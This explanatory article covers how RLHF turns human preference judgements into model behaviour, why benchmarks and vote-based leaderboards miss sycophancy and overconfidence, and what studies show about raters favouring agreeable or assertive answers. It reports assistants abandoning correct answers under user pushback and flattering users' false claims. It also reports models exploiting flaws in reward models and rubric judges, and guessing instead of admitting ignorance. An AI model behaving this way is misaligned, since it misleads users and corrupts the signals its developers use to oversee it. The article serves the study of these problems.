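# Why models trained with RLHF can score well on benchmarks yet behave poorly in deployment

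## How does RLHF turn human judgements into a model's behaviour?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to produce answers that people rate highly. People compare answers, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the language model then learns to give answers that the second model predicts people will prefer. Developers judge the result partly by benchmarks, which are fixed sets of prompts with a scoring rule for comparing models. A model can do well on benchmarks and still behave poorly in deployment, where real users bring their own histories, moods and follow-up questions. It may flatter them, state doubtful things with confidence or go along with their mistakes. Any explanation has to start with the training procedure, because each stage loses some of what the human raters knew or wanted.

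The method began with simulated robots and video games. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano et al., 2017) taught agents behaviours that a person can recognise but cannot easily demonstrate or write down as a formula, such as a robot's backflip. People watched pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, and chose the better one. About an hour of this feedback was enough for the backflip. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler et al., 2019) applied the method to pretrained language models, and *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon et al., 2020) used it to train models that summarise Reddit posts. Raters preferred the smaller model's summaries to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times its size that had only imitated human summaries. *Training language models to follow instructions with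 human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) extended the method to general instructions to produce InstructGPT. Raters preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

Human preference was both the training target and the main measure of success in this work. Ziegler and colleagues called it "perilous" to evaluate a model with the same pool of raters that trained it. A good result in such an evaluation shows that the model fits the raters' judgements, but not that those judgements capture what the developers care about.

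### From pretraining to preference data

Developers first pretrain the model to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, across a very large body of text. The model gains broad knowledge this way, but next-token prediction doesn't reliably teach it how an assistant should use that knowledge. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a misconception that half of all people believe. A useful model has to represent the misconception but should not assert it in half of its answers on the subject.

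Supervised fine-tuning narrows the model's behaviour by training it to imitate good answers that contractors have written to sample prompts. The InstructGPT team used about 13,000 prompts for this. Stiennon and colleagues point out that this training does not distinguish serious errors, such as invented facts, from harmless choices between synonyms. Good demonstrations also take a lot of work to write, and people often find it easier to judge answers than to write them.

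RLHF uses preference data, which record which of two or more answers to the same prompt a person preferred. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors through a screening test and had them rank between four and nine answers per prompt, for about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs. Ziegler and colleagues found in early experiments that people struggled to give consistent numerical scores, so comparisons have an advantage over marks out of ten.

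During training, the InstructGPT team told its contractors to consider truthfulness and possible harm, but to put helpfulness to the user first when these aims conflicted. For the final evaluations, the team told them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first instead. The contractors had not written most of the prompts, so they had to guess from the text what a user wanted. They agreed with one another 72.6% of the time.

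### The reward model

A reward model is a model trained on preference data to give each answer a single score. Ouyang and colleagues made theirs from a fine-tuned language model by replacing its last layer with one that outputs a single number. The usual way to fit such scores is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952 that links paired comparisons to a scale. For a prompt $x$ and two answers $A$ and $B$ with scores $r(x,A)$ and $r(x,B)$, the probability that a person prefers $A$ is

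$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,A)}}{e^{r(x,A)} + e^{r(x,B)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(d) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-d}}.$$

The probability depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding ten points to both doesn't change it. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings gives the chance that one beats the other.

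Fitting means choosing the scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Suppose 100 raters compare $A$ and $B$, and 60 choose $A$. With $d$ for the gap in score, the log-probability of those records is $60 \ln \sigma(d) + 40 \ln(1-\sigma(d))$. This is highest where $\sigma(d) = 0.6$, which gives

$$d = \ln\frac{0.6}{0.4} = 0.405.$$

An even split gives a gap of 0, and a split of 90 to 10 gives 2.197.

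This step doesn't check whether $A$ is true. The calculation uses only a prompt, two answers and a set of choices, so truth affects the gap only as far as raters notice it and let it influence them. If $A$ contains an error that 60 raters missed, or liked, the gap is still 0.405. The gap also doesn't show why the raters split. It is the same whether sixty people firmly favour $A$ and forty are firmly against it, or a hundred people each lean slightly towards it. Christiano and colleagues allowed for human error by assuming that a rater picks at random 10% of the time, but random errors favour neither answer, so a leaning that many raters share is still scored as though it were quality.

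A more basic objection to a single score comes from the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem of 1947, which *Lecture 8* of Nathan Lambert's course on RLHF cites. Under the theorem, a person's preferences fit on one numerical scale if they meet certain consistency conditions. The preferences in RLHF meet almost none of these conditions. They change while people label, depend on framing, and have several dimensions that the reward model has to reduce to one.

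Real datasets seldom contain many judgements of the same pair. Ziegler and colleagues had several labellers answer the same query in only 5% of cases. The reward model therefore has to generalise from rated answers to unrated ones. The InstructGPT reward models were 72.4% accurate at predicting the choices of contractors who had supplied their training data, and 69.6% accurate for other contractors. The contractors agreed with each other at about the same rate, so there was little room for a better fit on answers similar to those in the training data. The reward model's score is still a proxy reward, meaning that training optimises it in place of the true quality it stands for.

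### The training objective

The language model under training is known as the policy, seen as a distribution over answers to each prompt. During reinforcement learning the policy writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the policy's parameters to make high-scoring answers more probable. InstructGPT's algorithm was proximal policy optimisation (PPO). Ouyang and colleagues ran this stage on 31,000 prompts without any human labels, so the reward model had by then taken the raters' place. In the notation of Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, with the starting model as $\pi_{\text{start}}$, the objective is

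$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\Big[\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{start}}(\cdot \mid x)\big) \Big].$$

Here $x$ is a prompt from the training set $D$, and $y$ is an answer from the policy $\pi$. The first term is the average score of the policy's answers. The second is a penalty for moving away from the starting model, usually the one produced by supervised fine-tuning. The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares each answer's probability under the policy with its probability under the starting model. It takes the natural logarithm of the ratio and averages it over the policy's answers. If training has made an answer ten times as probable, the logarithm is 2.30. The divergence is zero when the two models behave identically.

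The constant $\beta$ is the optimisation strength, and a larger $\beta$ pushes the model harder towards high scores. For the answer that has become ten times as probable, the penalty is 2.30 points of reward at $\beta = 1$ and only 0.23 at $\beta = 10$. Many papers, including those on InstructGPT and on summarisation, instead use $\beta$ for the multiplier on the penalty, which is the reciprocal of the $\beta$ used here.

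Stiennon and colleagues say the penalty keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer. They say it also keeps the answers similar to those the reward model was trained on, for which its scores are somewhat reliable. In *Lecture 9*, Lambert calls the penalty the main practical tool against overoptimisation, which means pushing the proxy reward so far that true quality levels off or falls.

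The objective has an exact solution if one ignores the limits of real networks and algorithms:

$$\pi^{*}(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x,y)}.$$

Training in this ideal form reweights the answers the starting model could already produce, so an answer that starts with zero probability stays at zero. If two answers start out equally likely and their rewards differ by 0.405, they end up at 60% and 40% when $\beta = 1$, and at 88% and 12% when $\beta = 5$.

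The first InstructGPT models trained with RLHF did worse than GPT-3 on several public benchmarks, including the reading-comprehension tests SQuAD and DROP. Ouyang and colleagues then added a term to the objective that mixed in some ordinary next-token training. This greatly reduced the losses without lowering the raters' preference for the model, which shows that benchmark performance and human approval can change separately.

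### Best-of-N and other variants

A developer can also use a reward model without changing the policy. In best-of-N sampling, the developer draws N answers and keeps the one that the reward model scores highest. If 10% of single draws produce the kind of answer that gets the top scores, best-of-16 returns such an answer 81% of the time, since $1 - 0.9^{16} = 0.81$. A larger N has much the same effect as a larger $\beta$.

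Other variants change one part of the pipeline:

- Direct preference optimisation drops the separate reward model and the reinforcement-learning loop, because, as Rafailov and colleagues showed, a developer can fit the policy straight to the preference data and still aim at the same objective.
- AI feedback (RLAIF) puts a model in the human rater's place, as in *Constitutional AI* (2022), which used a short list of written principles and no human labels for harms.
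- Checkable rewards keep the objective but, as in *Tulu 3* (2024), replace the reward model with a function that verifies the answer, for instance by running unit tests on code or comparing a sum with its known result.

Of these, only checkable rewards add the test of correctness that the Bradley-Terry step lacks, and they need tasks whose answers a program can check. For open-ended tasks, many developers have turned to rubrics. A rubric divides quality into explicit criteria, a language model judges each one, and the results are combined into a single reward (*A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, 2026). This makes the standard easier to inspect, but the reward is still a proxy for quality. In an experiment in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), judges with the rubric preferred the model after training, but judges without it preferred the earlier version.

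### The mix of signals behind a deployed assistant

Commercial assistants are trained on several rewards rather than the single reward of textbook RLHF. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2025) gives the clearest description from a developer. To update a model in ChatGPT, the company fine-tunes a pretrained model on ideal responses written by people or existing models, then runs reinforcement learning with reward signals from a variety of sources. These signals cover whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow the company's published rules for model behaviour, and whether users like them. OpenAI says the choice of signals "and their relative weighting" shapes the model's final behaviour.

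The weights given to different reward signals can change which answer gets the higher reward. For example, one answer might correct a user's mistake and score 1 for correctness and 0 for approval, while another agrees with the user and scores 0 for correctness and 1 for approval. With weights of 0.6 on correctness and 0.4 on approval, the correction gets the higher reward. If the weights are swapped, the agreeable answer does, although both signals are as accurate as before. OpenAI believes a similar effect contributed to a faulty update of GPT-4o in April 2025, after it had added a signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks.

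OpenAI has not published how much weight it gives each reward signal. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, gives more detail. In the last stage of training, the total reward is a sum of three parts. Fixed rules score mathematics, code and logic. Reward models score general requests for helpfulness and safety. The third part rewards the model for keeping to one language, which slightly lowered its performance but made its reasoning easier to read. The preferences behind the helpfulness score came from another DeepSeek model, which judged each pair of answers four times. DeepSeek used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of 1,700 training steps, because it had found that longer use could teach the model to raise its score by exploiting faults in the reward model.

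So when a deployed assistant misbehaves, human feedback is one suspect among several, and outsiders can rarely see how much weight it had.

### Sycophancy and calibration

Sycophancy is agreeing with, flattering or validating users when they should be corrected or questioned. For example, someone tiling a floor tells an assistant that 17 rows of 6 tiles make 112 and asks where to order them. A sycophantic assistant recommends a shop without first correcting the total to 102. Shapira and colleagues use a narrower definition that suits measurement: how often a model endorses the user's position on prompts where that position is false. They exclude errors the model would make even if the user hadn't hinted at an opinion, since those come from a lack of competence.

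Calibration is how closely the confidence a model expresses matches how often it is right. For example, a weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days they gave a 70% chance of rain, and overconfident if it rains on only 40% of them. An assistant that sounds certain in every answer but is right in two-thirds of them is also overconfident.

A careful rater can catch sycophancy in a single answer if they know the user is wrong. Calibration is harder to judge because it depends on how often the model is right across many answers given with similar confidence, which a rater cannot see when comparing two replies to one question.

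## What does a benchmark score leave out?

Benchmarks can miss sycophancy and poor calibration because most test a model under conditions that seldom bring them out. The tester sends one neutral message asking a question with a known answer. A program or another model marks the reply, and the score is the average over all the questions. These conditions make tests easy to run and repeat, but they leave out much of what happens in deployment, where the person asking may be wrong about a fact, upset, or unwilling to accept the first answer.

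A model can therefore behave worse while its score stays the same. Suppose a developer tests two versions of an assistant on 1,000 neutral questions, and each gets 900 right. When a user states a wrong answer first, the old version corrects them 85% of the time and the new version 55% of the time. Both still score 90%, because no question in the benchmark contains a user's opinion. Adding a few such questions might not reveal the difference. If 20 of the 1,000 questions included a user's wrong answer, the new version would get 6 fewer right than the old one, lowering its score by 0.6 percentage points. The standard error of a 90% score on 1,000 questions is just under one point, so the developer could easily mistake the drop for noise. Researchers have produced this kind of pattern by training models to use a warmer tone, which left their benchmark scores intact.

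A benchmark question with a known answer must also contain everything needed to judge the reply. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone who asks about phones, meaning landlines, and gets an answer about mobile phones. A grader who sees only the question and the reply cannot tell that the answer is about the wrong kind of phone.

### Grading that rewards guessing

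The main argument of Kalai and colleagues concerns how benchmarks treat an admission of ignorance. Most give one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else, so "I don't know" earns the same as an error. A model that is 20% confident in its best guess earns 0.2 points on average by guessing and 0 by admitting that it doesn't know. If the benchmark takes off one point for each error, the guess earns

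$$0.2 \times 1 + 0.8 \times (-1) = -0.6$$

on average, and "I don't know" becomes the better reply.

The size of the penalty sets the confidence at which guessing starts to pay. Kalai and colleagues propose that each question should state a threshold $t$ and that an error should cost $t/(1-t)$ points. A model with a probability $p$ of being right then gains from answering when

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} > 0,$$

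which is true exactly when $p > t$. A threshold of 50% gives a penalty of 1 point, and a threshold of 90% gives a penalty of 9. (For 75% the paper prints a penalty of 2, but its formula gives 3.) Stating the threshold matters because otherwise a cautious model and a bold one may each do better under a different hidden penalty, and the ranking depends on which penalty the tester happened to choose.

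Kalai and colleagues checked ten popular benchmarks, including GPQA (graduate-level science questions) and SWE-bench (software repairs). Nine mark answers as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". The exception, WildBench, uses a language model to grade answers from 1 to 10, but even there "I don't know" may score lower than a passable answer with invented facts. They conclude that a few extra tests for hallucination (plausible but false statements) will have little effect while the main benchmarks reward guessing.

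OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a post that accompanied the paper, compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions that counts unattempted questions separately from errors (OpenAI, *Introducing SimpleQA*). The last two rows of the table apply the two marking schemes to the published figures.

| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
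| No specific answer | 52% | 1% |
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| Average score if errors cost nothing | 0.22 | 0.24 |
| Average score if each error costs one point | −0.04 | −0.51 |

On SimpleQA, the older o4-mini has slightly higher accuracy than gpt-5-thinking-mini, with 2 more right answers per 100 questions, but it also gave 49 more wrong ones. Of the questions each model answered, o4-mini got 24% right and gpt-5-thinking-mini got 46%. SimpleQA records all of this, but a leaderboard that reports only accuracy omits the difference in wrong answers.

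The two models differ in many other ways, so the comparison doesn't show whether benchmarks led o4-mini to guess. OpenAI says that evaluations encourage developers to build models that guess, but do not directly cause hallucinations. It supports the first claim with a proof about expected scores and a count of benchmarks. An experiment that changed the grading and then measured the models built under it would be stronger evidence. The link is more direct when the score is itself the training reward. If a model is trained with checkable rewards that give 1 for a right answer and 0 for everything else, a guess that might be right scores higher on average than declining to answer, so training pushes the model towards guessing.

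### Averages hide unreliable answers

A model can score 97% by failing the same 3% of questions every time or by failing any question 3% of the time. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark that distinguishes these two cases. It has 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 groups of four close variants, and the researchers asked each model every question six times.

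The five best of 18 models got between 96% and 98% right on a single try. Kelly and colleagues then calculated how often a model would answer all four variants in a group correctly on four tries each, which takes 16 right answers out of 16. On this measure the same five models averaged 86%. Differences between models also grew. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 percentage points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on a single try and 29.4 points behind on the stricter measure.

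Some of this drop is simple arithmetic. If GPT-6.2 Astra had an independent 97.8% chance of being right on every try, it would get 16 in a row right only 70% of the time. It did so 92.4% of the time, because its errors were concentrated on a few questions that it almost always got wrong. Across all the models, roughly half of the shortfall came from questions that a model failed on all six tries, and half from questions that it sometimes got right. Errors on the second kind of question are harder for a user to anticipate, since the model may have answered the same question correctly before.

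These figures don't estimate how often models fail at everyday requests, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model on a test panel had got wrong. Mistakes in reading images made up 73% of the wrong answers, and training for human approval isn't an obvious cause of those. Another 8% are more relevant to sycophancy. In these, the model accepted a false premise or gave the textbook answer to a well-known riddle even though the researchers had changed a key detail. Like most benchmarks, this one uses single messages from a neutral user, so it can't measure how much a user's insistence or distress would add to these errors.

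### When the leading models tie

Even as measures of ability, many benchmarks no longer separate the leading models. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call a benchmark saturated when the top models' scores are too close to tell apart statistically and are near the highest level that any model has reached. They examined 60 text benchmarks and found 29 with high or very high saturation, 14 of them very high. Their index compares the gap between the best and fifth-best scores, $s_1$ and $s_5$, with the standard error of that gap:

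$$S = e^{-R^2}, \qquad R = \frac{s_1 - s_5}{\mathrm{SE}}.$$

The index is close to 1 when the gap is small compared with the noise, and a value of 0.7 or more counts as high.

The count of 29 depends heavily on how Akhtar and colleagues calculate noise. They use the square root of the number of questions instead of the number itself, so that a few enormous benchmarks don't dominate the results. If the best model scores 92% and the fifth-best 90% on a test with 10,000 questions, treating it as 100 questions gives a standard error of 4 percentage points and an index of 0.78, which is high saturation. Counting all 10,000 questions gives a standard error of 0.4 points and an index of practically zero. When the researchers reran their analysis with full test sizes, the order of the benchmarks changed little (a rank correlation of 0.92), but only 18% of them stayed in the same category, so the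 ranking is stronger evidence than the count.

Developers often keep test questions private so that models cannot train on them. Akhtar and colleagues found no sign that this delays saturation, but their sample had only four private benchmarks. Larger tests were less saturated, which is partly an effect of the formula, since more questions mean a smaller standard error.

Readers of benchmark papers often can't tell whether a small lead is real. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) reports that Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 such papers and found that 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results. If two versions of a model tie on the standard benchmarks, or differ by an amount that nobody has tested statistically, the developer has to choose between them on other grounds, such as which version people prefer.

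### Leaderboards built on human votes

On Chatbot Arena, a public website launched in 2023, visitors type any prompt, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site ranks models by converting these votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, which developers also use to fit reward models. Visitors write their own prompts and bring their own misconceptions, so in this respect the Arena is closer to deployment than an exam is. But its score measures approval, so a high rank isn't an independent check on a model trained to win approval.

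The site's operators have shown that presentation affects the votes. In *Does style matter?* (2024), LMSYS, the research group then running the Arena, estimated the effect of length and formatting and recalculated the ranking without it. The order of the models changed, and the group concluded that style has a strong effect. Chen, Chiang and colleagues noticed that recent models seemed more expressive, and extended the method to emojis and emotional tone in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*. The operator, now called Arena, cautions that the analysis is observational. Cheerful answers may also tend to be better, in which case correcting for cheerfulness removes some real quality too. Such corrections also work only for features that a program can count or classify, such as length. A program would have much more difficulty detecting that an answer repeats a mistake the voter already believes.

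### Llama 4 Maverick and private testing

In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, a model that anyone can download. The launch announcement, which the software developer Simon Willison (2025) reproduced on his blog, advertised a score of 1417 on LMArena's leaderboard for "an experimental chat version" that people could not download. Willison also quotes LMArena as saying that Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". LMArena then added the public version to the leaderboard, where it ranked 32nd as of 12 April, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025).

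Meta explained that it experiments with many versions of its models. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that the leaderboard's rules did not specifically forbid customised versions. Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that "results were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*.

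The episode shows that a developer can present a vote-tuned model's score alongside a release that does much worse with voters. It is weaker evidence about why voters preferred the experimental version, whose answers may have been better as well as more appealing. The Decoder notes that score differences on the leaderboard are often small, so the fall in rank may exaggerate the difference in votes.

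*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) drew on records of 2 million comparisons involving 243 models and found that private testing went well beyond this one model. LMArena allowed developers to enter unreleased versions under aliases, collect votes and publish only the version they preferred. Meta tested 27 versions before the Llama 4 release. This is best-of-N sampling applied to whole models, with voters in place of the reward model.

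Choosing the highest of several scores overstates quality even when the models are identical, because the winner is the luckiest. Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. The margins of error were about 20 points, which implies a standard error of about 10. The best of 27 identical models would score, on average, about two standard errors, or 20 points, too high.

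Singh and colleagues simulated larger gains, but their figures conflict. Their paper gives about 100 points for 10 versions in one passage and about 50 points for 20 in another. In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena objects that the simulation used an arbitrary spread of scores. LMArena estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking to zero as new votes come in. On the Elo scale, an 11-point lead means winning 51.6% of the votes, and a 100-point lead means winning 64%.

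Much of the disagreement depends on whether the versions really differ. The effect of luck fades as new votes arrive, as LMArena says, but a real difference in appeal lasts. Two versions of a larger model, Aya-Vision-32B, scored 1059 and 1097 in the same experiment, although their margins of error overlap slightly. LMArena sees this kind of selection as a benefit. If testing helps models optimise for millions of people's preferences, it said in a statement that The Decoder quotes, "that's a positive thing". This is true to the extent that voters prefer the better answer, and the Arena's votes cannot measure whether they do.

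Singh and colleagues also tested the effect of training on data from the Arena. Raising the share of Arena data in a fine-tuning mixture from zero to 70% increased a model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test designed to resemble the leaderboard, from 23.5% to 49.9%. The gains on other tasks were limited. LMArena replies that ArenaHard consists of 500 fixed prompts judged by a language model, so the result is weak evidence about human votes. This is a fair objection to the size of the effect, but the model still improved much more on ArenaHard than on other tasks.

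Both sides have a stake in the argument. Several Cohere employees helped write the paper, and Cohere enters its own models on the leaderboard. LMArena was defending its own site. LMArena says any developer may test as many versions as its capacity allows. It also promised that if a developer had tested more than ten versions in parallel, it would mark the resulting score as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in.

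### What benchmarks still establish

Benchmark scores are still useful despite these problems. Ulurmak and Kurban conclude from 373 studies that scores remain useful evidence if one considers what the test measures, how the tester ran it and whether the model has seen the questions before. A large difference between two models on the same well-built test is informative. Akhtar and colleagues point out that saturation can even be good news, because if the best models all score near the top on a test of a clearly defined skill, they may have mastered it. Benchmarks can also reveal losses in ability that don't show up in human approval, as they did when the first InstructGPT models got worse at reading comprehension.

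Measuring sycophancy also requires benchmarks, because they show how a model answers without pressure from a user. If a model answers many questions correctly in a neutral test but gets them wrong after a user suggests a different answer, lack of knowledge is a poor explanation for the errors. Without the neutral results, a tester could not tell whether the model had given in to the user or had never known the answers.

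## Do human raters prefer flattering and confident answers?

On average, human raters have a modest preference for answers that agree with the user and sound confident, though most of the time they still prefer a well-explained correction to a convincing falsehood. Researchers disagree about how much of this preference is a fault. An answer that agrees with a user who is right deserves a high rating, so the size of the problem a study finds depends on whether it separates these answers from those that agree with a user who is wrong.

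### Assistants that gave way to users

The best-known evidence comes from Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. They tested five assistants from 2023, all trained with human feedback: Claude 1.3 and Claude 2 from Anthropic, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from OpenAI, and Llama 2 from Meta. They compared how each assistant behaved when the user did and didn't state an opinion.

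When the researchers asked the five assistants to comment on maths solutions, arguments and poems, the assistants were more positive if the user claimed to like the text or to have written it, and more negative if the user claimed to dislike it. The researchers also replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" to both correct and incorrect answers. Claude 1.3 then admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions, and GPT-4, which did so least often, on 42%. Overall, answers changed from right to wrong more often than from wrong to right. When a user suggested a wrong answer but said they were really not sure, accuracy still fell by up to 27%. When a user attributed a John Donne poem to Sylvia Plath, Claude 2 praised Plath's imagery, although it could name Donne as the poet when asked.

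Sycophancy was therefore common among assistants trained on human feedback. These tests can't show that the feedback caused the sycophancy, because they included no comparable assistants trained without feedback. Sharma and colleagues looked for the cause in the raters' choices.

### What raters chose in existing data

HH-RLHF is a public dataset from Anthropic in which crowdworkers chose between two answers. Sharma and colleagues took 15,000 pairs from its helpfulness portion and had GPT-4 compare the two answers in each pair on 23 features, such as how truthful, polite or concise they were. They then fitted a regression that predicts the rater's choice:

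$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\Big(\sum_{i} \alpha_i \phi_i\Big).$$

Here $\phi_i$ is 1 if answer $A$ has more of feature $i$, −1 if $B$ has more, and 0 if they are equal. The weight $\alpha_i$ measures how much that feature affects the choice when the other features are equal. This is the Bradley-Terry formula with the score gap split into parts a person can interpret. It correctly predicted 71.3% of held-out choices, about as many as a reward model with 52 billion parameters trained on the same data.

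Agreement with the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was among the best predictors of a rater's choice. Even the most influential feature had a modest effect, raising an answer's chance of being chosen from 50% to about 56%. An authoritative tone also ranked high, and ranked above agreement in some reruns of the analysis. The instructions given to GPT-4 described authoritative answers as confident, commanding or forceful ones that may lack nuance. Raters were also more likely to choose truthful answers.

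The agreement feature doesn't record whether the user was right. It also covers agreement with the user's preferences, which an assistant should usually respect. Truthfulness is a separate feature in the regression, so the 6-point effect applies to answers that GPT-4 judged, without checking a source, to be equally truthful. The regression shows that raters favoured agreement, but not how often they favoured it over a needed correction.

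### A convincing falsehood against a correction

Sharma and colleagues tested that choice directly with 266 misconceptions, such as the belief that the sun looks yellow from space. For each one, they generated an answer that corrected the user with an explanation and another that argued for the misconception. The sycophantic answer about the sun claimed that filters on NASA's cameras make it look white. Five crowdworkers then chose between the two answers without access to the internet or other ways of checking facts.

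People tended to choose the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder. Difficulty was based on the probability Claude 2 gave to each claim being true. The reward model used to train Claude 2 was given the same comparison. It had learned from human judgements of helpfulness and AI judgements of harm. It usually scored the explained correction higher, but for the hardest misconceptions it scored the sycophantic answer higher 45% of the time. When the correction was a single sentence, such as "I don't think that's right", the sycophantic answer scored higher 95% of the time.

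The 95% figure is weak evidence of a taste for flattery, since a one-line objection is a poor answer even when it is true. The 45% figure is more worrying, but it comes from a severe test. Sharma and colleagues told a model to deceive people, drew 4,096 answers per misconception and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. They did not select the corrections this way. A few of the hardest "misconceptions" are also debatable, including the claim that an average woman who struggled with her weight founded Weight Watchers. The researchers acknowledge that some of the statements may be true and call the dataset a proof of concept.

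The crowdworkers did not necessarily hold the misconceptions, so if they chose the sycophantic answer, it was because the argument persuaded them rather than flattered them. The experiment is therefore good evidence that raters can miss errors in well-written answers, but weaker evidence about what people prefer when an answer concerns their own beliefs.

### Confident wording hides errors

Raters may miss errors more often when an answer sounds confident. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) first examines what overall ratings capture. One group of crowdworkers rated 900 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they thought important. Another group marked the same texts for ten kinds of error. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the overall rating most, while factual errors and misstatements of information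 the user had supplied lowered it much less.

Different people gave the ratings and marked the errors, so this result could mean that the raters cared less about factual errors or that they didn't notice them. Crowdworkers agreed with one another less about factual errors (0.64 on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement) than about refusals (0.94), which suggests that trouble noticing errors explains at least part of the result.

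In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues used hidden instructions to make models write either authoritatively and persuasively or in a "cautious, defensive and uncertain way". They checked 300 of the answers for each kind of error and compared their results with the crowdworkers'. The crowdworkers found too few factual errors overall, missing more in assertive answers and fewer in cautious ones. They also marked more factual errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, although the researchers had found fewer in the cautious answers. The cautious answers were often shorter and so had fewer claims to get wrong, but the crowdworkers' judgments did not reflect this.

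Assertiveness and overall quality ratings had a correlation of 0.68. This doesn't show that assertiveness raised the quality ratings, since good answers may simply sound more assertive. The comparison with the researchers' own labels is better evidence, because it shows that the same crowdworkers made different mistakes depending on tone. Its main weakness is that the researchers tested their own hypothesis against labels they had supplied, which they describe as not strictly unbiased.

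This can discourage calibration, because raters like an answer less and suspect it of more errors when it honestly expresses doubt. Hosking and colleagues looked for an effect of these preferences on trained models and found that Llama 2 13B, which Meta trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than Cohere's Command 52B at the same quality rating. They call this finding preliminary because the two models differ in many ways besides RLHF.

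### When the user deserves agreement

In October 2026, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta challenged the idea that raters generally reward flattery. Their paper, *From Preference Data to Personalization*, examines three possible sources of sycophancy, which are preference data, the rubrics of AI judges, and the user profiles that assistants receive. They count agreement as a fault only when the user's claim doesn't warrant it.

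Their grader is a language model that first labels each claim the user makes as valid, partially valid, invalid, unsupported, contested, value-based or unverifiable. It then rates the answer's agreeability on a seven-point scale, from 0 (a strong challenge) to 6 (explicit validation). A separate flag marks inappropriate agreement, meaning the answer failed to challenge a claim that needed correcting. The reply "Yes, exactly" gets a 6 whether the user says that 17 rows of 6 tiles make 102 tiles or 112, but it is flagged only for 112, which is wrong.

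On 299 test cases, the grader matched the majority view of three of the researchers 92% of the time. In all 24 disagreements, it flagged an answer the majority had passed, so it tends to overcount sycophancy. It is less dependable at comparing two answers. When the team had two other language models regrade many of the same pairs, any two graders agreed only 54% to 61% of the time on which answer was more agreeable or whether the two tied.

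The team applied the grader to HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena votes and Community Alignment, a dataset of choices by annotators in five countries. The table gives the share of comparisons in which the preferred answer was more, equally or less agreeable than the other, with margins in percentage points.

| | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred answer more agreeable | 35.5% | 28.4% | 15.8% |
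| Equally agreeable | 39.6% | 51.8% | 69.8% |
| Less agreeable | 24.9% | 19.8% | 14.3% |
| **Margin (more minus less)** | **+10.6** | **+8.6** | **+1.5** |
| Margin on valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Margin on invalid moral claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |
| Margin for inappropriate agreement | +2.3 | +2.0 | +0.1 |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues found a small preference for agreement, with many ties, and it was often largest when the user was right. They argue that these figures weaken the simple account in which human feedback teaches models to flatter, because that account predicts a broad preference for agreement that is clearest when the user is wrong. Preferred answers were only slightly more likely to contain inappropriate agreement. They were also less likely to challenge a valid claim, by 4.1 points in Chatbot Arena and 2.5 in HH-RLHF, so some of the apparent preference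 for agreement is a reasonable dislike of unwarranted correction.

Other evidence also suggests that people prefer flattery only weakly. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), people chose the more sycophantic version of an answer about 50% of the time, while language models acting as judges chose it about 75% to 85% of the time.

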